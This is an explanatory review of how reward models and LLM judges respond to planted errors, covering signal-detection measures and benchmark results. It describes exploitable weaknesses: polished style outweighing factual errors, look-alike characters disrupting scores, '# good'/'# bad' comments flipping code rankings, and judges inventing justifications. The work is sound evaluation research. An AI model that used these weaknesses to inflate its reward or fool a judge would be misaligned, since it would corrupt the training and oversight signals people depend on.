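Two models can also have similar accuracy for opposite reasons. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. They were about equally good at distinguishing examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, so gemma needed to call it more often and Phi less often.

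Dong and colleagues also had the problem with *c* that appears in the worked example. On a benchmark with yes-or-no labels, *c* depends on the mix of examples, so they couldn't compare it across benchmarks. They therefore built a test, FLIPACT, in which a rule calculates how strong the case for acting is. Each question describes an object that is *v* steps away from its normal state and a tool that would move it by *m* steps, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The evidence in favour is the distance that the tool removes:

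$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + m|$$

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. Both cases require the same knowledge about humidifiers, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A model's sensitivity is the slope of its rate of "yes" answers against Δ*U*, and its criterion is the value of Δ*U* at which that rate crosses 50 per cent.

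Across 44 models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters but crossed 50 per cent at +2.18 and −1.10. The models also responded to whether an action helped, but hardly at all to how much it helped. None said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

The researchers then tried to change the criterion and sensitivity. They shifted the internal activations of four models towards answering "yes", and trained each model to imitate its own shifted copy. The criterion moved, sensitivity didn't change significantly, and accuracy on new questions rose by one to five points. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. These were decisions about tools, so the figures don't carry over to reward models. But they show why it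 matters which quantity is at fault, since making a judge readier to object will do little to help it catch subtle errors that it can't distinguish from harmless edits.

It can be hard to tell which of the two has changed. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, a stricter prompt. Under the original prompt, it had preferred one of two equally good answers in 25.8 per cent of comparisons, and the stricter prompt brought this down to zero. However, its success at picking the better answer when the difference was small also fell, from 94 to 50 per cent, because it now called ties. This looks like a shift in criterion, but the data were too sparse to rule out a loss of sensitivity as well. Usami and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference in sensitivity doesn't show that there is none. That takes an equivalence test, which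 checks whether the difference lies within a margin set in advance. (*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to models that oversee other models, and asks whether longer records of the work shift the overseer's criterion.)

### Measuring detection and weighting

We can conclude that a reward model doesn't detect subtle errors if *d′* for subtle mutants is close to zero and the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude values large enough to matter. This conclusion applies only to the model and errors tested.

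The claim that a reward model detects subtle errors but deducts too little for them is about the size of the score drop among detected errors of equal severity. With a judge, the tester can pick out the explanations that identify the planted error and compare the deductions. With a single-score reward model, counting an error as detected when its drop exceeds the threshold biases the comparison, because selecting large drops guarantees a large average. In the worked example, the subtle mutants with drops above 0.6 have an average drop of 0.81, against 1.26 for the conspicuous ones, so the sixfold difference shrinks to about 1.6-fold. The control edits with drops above 0.6 have an average drop of 0.78, even though they contain no errors.

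To avoid this, the tester rewords each original and its mutant several times in the same harmless ways. They then use some of the rewordings to decide which errors the model detected, and the others to measure the drop.

The rewordings also help to interpret an average drop in score. An average drop of 0.2 can arise because the reward model reacts weakly to every subtle error, lowering the score by 0.2 each time, or because it misses five in six and penalises the rest in full, by 1.2. The distribution of the drops helps to distinguish these cases. With the noise from the worked example, about 2 per cent of the drops would exceed 1.0 in the first case, compared with about 12 per cent in the second. Averaging over 16 rewordings would cut the noise from 0.4 to 0.1, if the noise in different rewordings is independent. The drops would then either cluster around 0.2 or split into two groups, near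 0 and near 1.2.

Even a consistent drop of 0.2 may have nothing to do with truth. In the Schrödinger's cat example, a reward model might score the word "superposition" higher than "entanglement" regardless of which is correct. FLIPACT's design suggests checking this by adding a prompt about two particles with linked states, where "entanglement" is correct and "superposition" is the error. If the model only favors one word, swapping in the error will lower the score in one prompt and raise it in the other, and the two changes will cancel out. If it reacts to the error, the sum of the two drops will be positive.

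That still leaves two explanations for a small, consistent drop in score that depends on whether the statement is true. The model may treat the statement as clearly wrong but give factual errors little weight, or it may give them full weight but have only weak evidence that this statement is wrong. Scores on the original prompts can't distinguish these, but adding the correct fact to the prompt may help. If the drop then grows from 0.2 to 1.2, the model probably lacked the knowledge. If it stays at 0.2, low weight is more likely, though the model may also have failed to use the fact. Outside testing can't show much more than this when the model outputs only a score.

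### Measuring what cancels an error

The remaining claim is that length or polish makes up for an error. Testers can measure this by how much padding it takes to bring a mutant back to the original's score. If each sentence of padding added 0.1 points in the worked example, two sentences would make up for the subtle error and twelve for the conspicuous one. The drop and the gain are both in the same model's points, so the scale cancels out and testers can compare the number of sentences across models.

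Measuring how much a sentence of padding changes a reward model's score takes some care. Long and short answers in an ordinary dataset also differ in other ways. Asking a language model to lengthen an answer gives a better comparison, but the model may make other improvements too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how much this can matter. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. One review was full of misspellings, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6.

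Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has misspellings, correctly gives an effect of zero. When they applied this method to several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

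The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever else the answer contains. But padding might add 0.1 to a correct answer and nothing to one with a glaring error, so the tester should measure the gain from padding on the version with the error as well as on the original.

### Pairing, resampling and sample size

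Each mutant is scored against its own original, so the score drop already removes differences in quality between answers. To compare subtle with conspicuous errors, the tester should insert one of each into separate copies of the same source answer and subtract one score drop from the other.

Mutants from the same answer are not independent, however. A reward model that has no information about botulism may miss every error in the honey answer. To get confidence intervals that account for this, the tester draws source answers at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each answer together, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did this 10,000 times in their bias tests, and resampled comparisons together when they shared sentence templates. Usami and colleagues likewise treat each task as one unit, and don't count a pair shown again in reverse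 order as new evidence.

Measuring the reaction to subtle errors takes a larger sample. In the worked example, about 63 source answers, each with one subtle mutant and one control edit, give an 80 per cent chance of showing that the mutants lower the score more than the control edits do. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a *d′* of 0.5 would run from about −0.1 to 1.1 with 25 of each, and from about 0.2 to 0.8 with 100 of each. Adding source answers helps more than making more mutants per answer. If the score drops within an answer have a correlation of 0.3, five mutants from each of 20 answers give about as much information as 45 independent mutants.

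### Unequal spreads and tied scores

The formula for *d′* assumes that mutants and control edits have equally wide distributions. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that this assumption often fails in experiments with people, where the evidence tends to vary more when there is something to detect. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found a similar imbalance in language models. The study used the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature.

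Mutants are likely to have the wider distribution, because some errors get a large penalty and others none. If one in six subtle errors costs 1.2 points and the rest cost nothing, the standard deviation of their drops is 0.6 instead of 0.4. The usual correction divides by an average of the two spreads:

$$d_a = \frac{\mu_M - \mu_C}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_C^2)/2}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops, for mutants (*M*) and control edits (*C*). For a judge that gives only verdicts, *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* has a version that uses the hit and false-alarm rates:

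$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big[z(H) - s\,z(FA)\big]$$

The ratio *s* is σ<sub>C</sub>/σ<sub>M</sub>. One pair of rates isn't enough to estimate it, so the judge has to give graded ratings as well.

For the one-in-six errors, *d<sub>a</sub>* is 0.39, which corresponds to an area of 0.61 if the distributions are normal. The true area is lower, 0.58, because a mixture of large drops and no drops isn't normal. When the scores are available, it's safer to find the area by counting the mutant–control pairs in which the mutant has the larger drop than to rely on a formula.

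Judges often score on a coarse scale, such as 1 to 10, which makes most drops zero. Suppose a judge takes one point off 20 per cent of subtle mutants and 10 per cent of control edits, and leaves the rest unchanged. These rates give a *d′* of 0.44, which implies an area under the ROC curve of 0.62. Comparing every mutant with every control edit directly, and counting a tie as half, gives 0.55. The normal formula gives a higher figure because it assumes finer distinctions than the judge's scores contain.

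Testers should report how they count ties, because the choice can change the result. Usami and colleagues count a tie as a miss when one answer is better, which makes sense if a tie lets the error through. Some judges output a probability for each verdict, which is a finer measure than the verdict itself. Wu and colleagues used such probabilities for the judges in their benchmark.

A rate of 0 or 100 per cent makes *z* infinite. The standard correction, which Cacioli also used, adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. A judge that catches 50 of 50 errors then has a hit rate of 99 per cent.

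### Testing whether a reaction is real

Even with a good measure, a difference may be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* tests for this by calculating, for each preference pair, how much the model's confidence in the better answer, σ(*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>r</sub>*), falls after an edit. If the edit has no systematic effect, a fall should be as likely as a rise of the same size. The method therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, repeats this for *B* rounds, and counts the number of rounds, *b*, in which the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

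The same test works for mutants. For each source answer, the tester subtracts the score drop caused by the subtle error from the drop caused by the conspicuous one. With ten source answers, the differences have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, and only one is as extreme as all ten being positive.

A tiny effect can be statistically significant in a large sample, so *Reward Auditor* also requires a minimum effect size before it counts a model as vulnerable. Its effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, whereas *d′* divides by the spread after control edits. The method also corrects for multiple testing. With ten kinds of edit and 26 reward models, there are 260 tests, and about 13 would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

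Changes to the answers disrupted the 26 models more than noise in the prompts did. On chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, and translating the answers into another language did so for 22. Effects on mathematics and code were much smaller. Most of these edits are control edits, so the results show the background noise from which a tester has to distinguish a reaction to an error, not the reaction itself. Some of the synonyms may have changed the meaning, in which case lower confidence would be justified.

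The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts training results. They took five reward models with low measured vulnerability and five with high, and used each to train one policy on clean data and one on data with the edits. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the policy trained on edited data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation is strong, but ten models chosen from the two extremes tend to show a stronger one than a random sample would.

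### Reliability coefficients that describe the test set

Testers sometimes borrow statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed to assess exams. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that some of these statistics can provide very little information about the judge. For each short science answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which of ten listed points were present. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The study then calculated KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. Across 180 answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

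A perfect judge would therefore have got almost the same mediocre KR-20. KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ in quality and how the checklist points relate to one another, and with only one judge and one prompt, it cannot separate the judge's errors from these effects. In simulations with the judge's measured error rate of 4.72 per cent, changing only the spread in answer quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

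Two other coefficients had similar problems. For the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68, depending on the pass mark. Readers can mistake this index for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the same verdicts, because it treats the ten points as a sample from a larger set and counts the sampling as error.

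Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient for the correct verdicts, to show what a perfect judge would score on the same answers. The same caution applies to mutants, because a correlation between score drop and severity will be low if all the planted errors are about equally severe, even if the reward model weighs them correctly.

The error rates are the most informative numbers in the study. The judge accepted 10.4 per cent of absent points and rejected 0.1 per cent of present ones. If catching an absent point counts as a hit, this gives a *d′* of about 4.3 and a *c* of about 0.9, so the judge was very good at telling the two apart but lenient. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so whoever maintains the checklist could start by rewriting those five.

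## What tests of single-score reward models have found

Published tests of reward models rarely report *d′* or average score drops. Most use pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Accuracy doesn't depend on a model's scale, and a model whose scores were unaffected by the errors would get about 50 per cent. But accuracy can't show how much a model deducts for an error, because a correct answer that scores 0.01 higher counts the same as one that scores 10 higher. These tests therefore provide evidence on whether reward models detect subtle errors and whether style makes up for them, but very little on whether models detect the errors and deduct too little.

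### When the wrong answer has the better style

Earlier benchmarks often paired a better answer from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, the 2024 benchmark that includes the Schrödinger's cat example, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs. For 183 chat questions, they showed GPT-4o how to corrupt a sentence and had it put a factual error into its own correct answer, then people checked both versions. For 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one wrong, so these errors are GPT-4o's own mistakes. Another 441 pairs test whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

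One of the programming errors is very hard to see. The task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function and includes the false claim that the function rounds this way. Python actually rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14.

Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, bold type and lists. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, which Liu and colleagues sort into three levels of difficulty:

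| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy of the 36 models in the full results, at 70.1 per cent. It scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones. The last figure is this one model's result, though Liu and colleagues present it as the performance of state-of-the-art models in general. Ten of the 36 models scored above 50 per cent on hard comparisons, and two reached 69.

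The chat questions are the most relevant part because their wrong answers contain factual errors. The Skywork model scored 94.7 per cent on easy chat comparisons, 80.0 on normal ones and 33.9 on hard ones. It usually gave the correct answer the higher score when both had the same style, so it must have detected many of the errors, but it often scored the wrong answer higher when that answer had a richer style. This supports the claim that style makes up for errors. Low scores on the hard chat comparisons were common, with 29 of the 36 models below 50 per cent.

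Assuming that the differences in score are normally distributed gives a rough estimate of style's effect. An accuracy of 80.0 per cent then means that the error lowered an answer's score by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Richer style raised the wrong answer's relative score by 1.26 standard deviations and the correct answer's by 0.78. For this model, style mattered about as much as a factual error, or somewhat more.

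The styles also differ in content, so it's less clear how much of this is a fault. The concise chat answers average about 40 tokens, while the detailed and formatted wrong answers average 489. A reader might reasonably prefer a long, useful answer with one minor error to a single correct sentence, and nobody rated how severe the errors were. Comparing the two detailed styles is fairer, because GPT-4o made the plain version by removing the formatting without changing the content. Even then, the detailed wrong answers to chat questions are about 16 per cent longer than the correct ones.

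Liu and colleagues did not measure how conspicuous the errors in RM-Bench were. The examples they gave GPT-4o include listing Ubuntu, an operating system, as a web browser and crediting Isaac Newton with the theory of relativity. Many readers would spot both. RM-Bench therefore shows that style can outweigh factual errors, but not that this happens more with subtle errors than with obvious ones.

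Not all scorers favour long, formatted answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that scores an answer by the probability it gives to the text, did better on hard chat comparisons (80.3 per cent) than on easy ones (72.9). The training data seem to matter a lot. Liu and colleagues tested four 13-billion-parameter reward models from one series, each trained on different preference data. The one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, scored 87.0 per cent on easy comparisons and only 15.5 on hard ones. The one trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, had a much smaller gap, scoring 69.2 per cent on easy comparisons and 49.7 on hard ones.

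In programming, the main problem is weak error detection rather than style. No model averaged more than 59.4 per cent on the code pairs across all three levels. The results for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, also suggest this. If the model had detected the errors but an overall score had hidden this, its correctness score should still separate right answers from wrong ones. It did so clearly only for the safety pairs, where one answer refuses and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

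These results are two years old, and reward models have changed since. In their 2025 work on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues reported RM-Bench scores for 17 reward models they had trained. Three were deliberately trained on reversed labels. The other 14 had average scores between 65.9 and 71.2 per cent, about the same as the 2024 leaders. But these models came from experiments with training settings, so their scores don't show what the best models can do.

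The evidence of progress is clearer on RewardBench 2's factuality questions, where the scorer has to pick the one accurate answer out of four. The Skywork model that led RM-Bench in 2024 gets 69.9 per cent of these right, and its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gets 84.6 per cent with the same 8 billion parameters. Supporting a claim that current reward models put style before facts would require rerunning the nine comparisons on a current model, rather than quoting the 46.6 per cent.

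### When the style stays the same

In RM-Bench, the detailed correct and wrong answers differ in wording as well as in the error. In the cat example, the formatted wrong answer is a different text from the correct one and mentions entanglement three times. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, instead edited finished Korean answers, which keeps the two versions closer together.

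The KUDGE benchmark consists mainly of questions about Korean culture, with answers from 31 language models and human ratings. To test for factual errors, the researchers sampled 106 answers that people had rated above four out of five and removed 18 unsuitable ones, such as invented stories. An annotator put false information into the remaining 88, changing a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. The researchers dropped 34 answers because the reviewers couldn't identify the error, and kept the 54 that all three reviewers called wrong.

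The dropped answers make up 39 per cent of the total. Some may not have contained a real error. Others probably contained the subtlest errors in the set, which at least one reviewer missed even when judging the altered passage itself. The errors in the remaining 54 answers are therefore easier to recognise than those in the full set.

Two reward models scored the true and false versions of these 54 answers. OffsetBias-RM-8B gave the true version the higher score in 23 cases (42.6 per cent) and FsfairX-RM-8B in 21 (38.9 per cent). These results are too close to 50 per cent to show that the models favour false statements. Random choice would give a result at least as far from 27 out of 54 as OffsetBias-RM-8B's about 34 per cent of the time, and at least as far as FsfairX-RM-8B's about 13 per cent of the time.

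The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 30 to 56 per cent for OffsetBias and 27 to 52 per cent for FsfairX, do rule out good detection. On KUDGE's ordinary pairs, where people had rated one answer above three and the other at two or below, the same models scored 89.1 and 90.2 per cent. So they could usually separate good Korean answers from bad ones, but there is no sign that they detected the planted errors. This is the most direct support for the claim that reward models don't detect some factual errors at all, though it comes from two models and 54 answers.

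Both models did much better on RM-Bench. On chat comparisons in which both answers had the same style, OffsetBias scored 80.7 per cent and FsfairX 72.1. Missing knowledge is a plausible reason for the difference, because the developers trained these reward models on English data, which may contain much less about Korean customs than about who developed relativity. The size of the errors could also explain it, because 34 of the 54 errors in KUDGE change a single word, while a long wrong answer in RM-Bench can repeat its error several times. Adding the correct fact to the KUDGE prompts would help separate the two explanations.

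KUDGE also has a breakdown by size of change, but only for judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the altered answers one at a time and explained their grades, and Son and colleagues counted how often the explanation identified the error:

| Size of change | Number of errors | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |

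Larger changes were easier to catch, and Son and colleagues suggest this is because they alter the overall context. A changed paragraph may also be a more serious error, and it gives the judge more false statements to find. The two judges did better when they saw the true and false versions side by side. GPT-4o chose the true version 36 times and Claude 37 times, which is more than chance would explain. GPT-4o identified the actual error in 26 cases and Claude in 32. GPT-4o justified its choice with an invented reason in 13 cases and Claude in 16.

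The hardest questions in KUDGE come from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each of 99 questions, in Korean and in English. Four reward models gave the correct solution the higher score only 9 to 34 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Skywork-Reward-27B scored the correct solution higher in only nine of the Korean pairs and ten of the English pairs, although it did so in over 80 per cent of pairs from easier exam questions.

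Son and colleagues suggest that the reward models did badly because they are relatively small. But a model that didn't understand the science would score about 50 per cent. To score 9 per cent, it has to react consistently to some difference between the right and wrong solutions. If GPT-4o's wrong solutions were longer or sounded more confident, this would be another case of style outweighing an error. The low score could also be an artefact of how the researchers chose the pairs. Comparing the lengths of the right and wrong solutions would be an easy first check.

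### Where the error sits

Neither RM-Bench nor KUDGE has control edits, so an altered answer could score low simply because it was altered. The planted-error test in *Long-form RewardBench* addresses this by altering both answers. The researchers took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o then wrote a false statement and a similar but true one to fit the same place in the answer. Inserting the false statement produced the wrong answer, and inserting the true one produced the correct answer. A second version used harmful and harmless statements.

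The number of places to insert an error rises with length, from one in the shortest answers to eight in the longest, but each pair probably contains only one error. One pair for each place gives 36 pairs per prompt, or 7,200 for 100 prompts and two kinds of error, which is exactly the number the researchers report. If the longest answers contained eight false statements each, they would be easier to mark down than short answers with one, and the effect of length would be impossible to interpret.

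One study tested a single-score model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and a judge, GPT-4o. The Skywork model was more accurate when the error was near the end of the answer, and answer length made little difference. GPT-4o was more accurate with short answers, and in long ones it did worst when the error was in the middle. The results appear only as charts, so the exact size of these effects is hard to tell.

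The researchers suggest that the Skywork model's preference for late errors comes from its training. The two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards, so a model may learn to give more weight to the later part of its input. Another possible reason is that single-score models usually take the score from the last token, which may carry more information about the text just before it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

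Whatever the cause, the same kind of error can be easier or harder for a reward model to detect depending on where it is, so a test that compares typos with factual errors has to put both in similar places. Errors that are conspicuous to a reader may also not be the ones the model detects best. People might well be most likely to notice an error in the opening sentence, where this model was worst at detecting errors.

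### Natural errors are harder to detect

The factual errors in KUDGE, the long-answer test and the chat part of RM-Bench are all planted. Malik and colleagues compared planted errors with natural ones when they built the factuality part of RewardBench 2. They had nine language models answer real users' questions, sometimes normally and sometimes with an instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped the answers into sets of one accurate and three inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set, and the researchers dropped the sets where its choice disagreed with GPT-4o's labels, about 30 per cent.

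Malik and colleagues tried versions of the test with only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture of both. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only natural errors, so they suggested that reward models are good at picking up induced errors. The finished test has slightly more induced errors than natural ones, because natural errors alone would have left too few questions. Its scores are therefore probably higher than they would be on natural errors alone. In Mohammadi's smaller comparison at the simulated support desk, the judge also caught a smaller share of natural failures than of planted ones.

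There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. A model instructed to make errors may make several, or cruder ones, such as the "bat-smacking bonus" in the cricket answer. The labels for natural errors may also be less reliable. An answer counts as accurate if both labelling models label it accurate, so an answer containing an error they both missed could be marked as correct. A reward model that detected the error would then lose a point.

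RewardBench 2 can't show why a reward model picks a wrong answer. Its four candidate answers can come from different language models and differ in length, tone and formatting. When Malik and colleagues took all four from the same language model, the test became neither clearly easier nor clearly harder, and scores on the two versions correlated above 0.85. But answers from one language model can differ in style too. A reward model that gives an inaccurate answer the highest score may have missed the error, or it may have detected it but given more weight to style. Testers could find out which by rewriting all four answers in the same style and scoring them again.

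### Comparing visible flaws with factual errors

None of these studies measures reactions to a surface flaw and a factual error of equal severity on the same scale, so none answers the question directly. The closest comparison is between the Focus and factuality parts of RewardBench 2. Both use one good answer and three bad ones, but the bad answers in Focus respond to a slightly different question. For example, when a user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one bad answer describes the long-term environmental effects. Most people who read the question would probably notice the mismatch, although nobody checked.

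Leading reward models do better on Focus. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time on Focus and 84.6 per cent of the time on factuality. For the older Skywork model, the figures are 96.2 and 69.9 per cent. This looks like the expected bias, but results for the models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves make it less straightforward. They started from the same language models and used two different collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs, with GPT-4o's judgements as labels, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The table shows the best model for each combination:

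| Starting model | Preference pairs | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5% | 92.3% |

Models trained on the Skywork pairs were about 30 percentage points better at rejecting off-topic answers than inaccurate ones, while those trained on the Tulu pairs showed almost no gap. A larger, 70-billion-parameter model trained on the Tulu pairs did better on factuality (79.6 per cent) than on Focus (63.2 per cent). So single-score reward models don't necessarily react more to the more visible flaw, and the choice of training data can remove or reverse the difference.

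The comparison has a weakness, because an answer to the wrong question is usually worse than an answer with one wrong fact. Perhaps a scorer should be better at rejecting off-topic answers. The same applies to the safety pairs in RM-Bench, where the leading Skywork model averaged 95.7 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent on the chat questions. Telling a refusal from instructions for robbing a bank is easier than noticing a wrong fact, but a mistake may also do more harm.

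For true surface flaws such as typos, the best evidence is reWordBench. Wu and colleagues took pairs of answers from the older RewardBench and applied 28 kinds of edit, most of which treat both answers alike. They then checked whether the better answer still got the higher score. Because a typo edit puts typos into both answers, this doesn't show how many points a typo costs. It does show how much such damage interferes with a model's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. These are the accuracies of two single-score models before and after three of the edits:

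| Edit to the prompt and both answers | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | internlm2-20b-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in 30 per cent of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |

The third edit replaces ordinary letters with characters that look the same to a reader but that a computer stores differently, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". This did far more damage than obvious typing errors in almost a third of the words. Paraphrasing, which should keep the meaning, also did more damage than the typing errors, although the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have improved some of the worse answers.

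These results suggest that reward models may not respond to the same flaws that people notice. A typo is conspicuous to a reader because it interrupts reading, but language models are trained on text with a great many typos, which may have made them less sensitive to typos. Typos could still affect the scores, since Wu and colleagues report that some edits changed scores drastically even though they hardly affected which answer came first.

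One of the edits to computer programs treats the two answers differently, and it had some of the largest effects in the study. Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but six of the seven single-score models gave the correct program the higher score less than 40 per cent of the time. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93 to 22 per cent. Its accuracy stayed at 93 per cent when both programs had "# bad" on every line, so the fall came from labelling the two programs differently. A programmer might reasonably mark down code full of such comments, but not enough to rank a program that fails above one that works.

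## What tests of reasoning judges and step-by-step reward models have found

Judges and process reward models examine an answer in more detail than a single-score reward model does, so they should be better at catching errors only a few words long. Developers use scores from both in training. Ghafouri gives the example of Doctor-R1, a medical AI agent whose reward included a judge's score for each turn.

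### A judge that let most misspellings pass

The FBI benchmark, from *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), tests judges on an unusually wide range of planted errors. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo answer several hundred prompts and then damage its own answers in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, reversing facts or getting sums wrong. Graduate students checked the edits. The benchmark has 1,884 answers with a planted error and 516 with a harmless edit.

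GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge. It saw one answer at a time, explained its assessment and gave a score. The score stayed the same for 57 per cent of the flaws in long-form writing (including spelling and grammar errors), 54 per cent of the factual errors and 25 per cent of the reasoning errors.

The judge penalised misspellings less often than reversed facts, even though misspellings are more conspicuous. It left the score unchanged for 80 per cent of the misspellings, compared with 46 per cent of the facts that the edit had turned into their opposites. Anyone can see that "tocixity" is wrong, whereas spotting a reversed fact often takes some knowledge of the subject. Incoherence is also easy to see, but it was at the opposite end of the range from misspellings, with the judge penalising about 90 per cent of the answers that the edit had made incoherent.

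This counts against a simple rule that more visible flaws lower scores more, but it isn't a fair test of visibility. A misspelling does little harm, so leaving the score unchanged may be right. The benchmark has no category of factual errors as trivial as a typo, and nobody measured how many readers would notice each error.

In another setup, the judge also received the original answer as a reference. Here the researchers counted the damaged answers that still got 10 out of 10, which fell to 26 per cent for long-form flaws, 11 per cent for factual errors and 4 per cent for reasoning errors. They also published the scores in bands, so it's possible to see roughly how much each error cost:

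| Planted error | Score unchanged, no reference | 10 out of 10, with reference | 9 out of 10, with reference | Below 8, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 80% | 14% | 72% | 10% |
| Bad grammar | 57% | 11% | 55% | 24% |
| Incoherence | 10% | 2% | 5% | 82% |
| Wrong number | 59% | 8% | 28% | 43% |
| Reversed fact | 46% | 0% | 12% | 84% |
| Removed fact | 64% | 52% | 26% | 7% |
| Wrong calculation | 23% | 4% | 4% | 88% |

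When given the reference answer, the judge usually deducted one point for a misspelling and more than two for a reversed fact. We would expect the opposite from a scorer that detects factual errors but deducts too little for them. This result applies only to a judge that has the correct answer. The judge also withheld full marks from 37 per cent of the answers with harmless edits, so some of the one-point deductions may have been for any difference from the reference.

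A detailed rubric made the judge more reluctant to deduct points but, as measured by *d′*, better at telling errors from harmless edits. Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that simpler prompts worked better, because the judge penalised fewer errors with the rubric. With the simple prompt, the score changed for 46 per cent of factual errors and 29 per cent of harmless edits, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5. With the rubric, it changed for 27 per cent of factual errors but only 4 per cent of harmless edits, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. These values are rough, because the rubric came with a three-point scale and many of the harmless edits were paraphrases, which change far more words than a typo does.

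When GPT-4-Turbo compared two answers side by side with the most detailed instructions, it preferred the wrong version in only 2 of 483 factual pairs. Its other misses were mostly ties, or verdicts that flipped when the order of the answers changed. But when the edits added an incorrect assumption about what the user wanted, it preferred the damaged answer in 65 of 81 pairs, perhaps because the extra material looked like an improvement.

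### Errors that appear in the explanation but not in the score

Doddapaneni and colleagues tested whether the judge had noticed any of the errors it didn't penalise. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanations for 904 damaged answers that had kept their original score, and it found that 140 of the explanations, or 15 per cent, mentioned a mistake.

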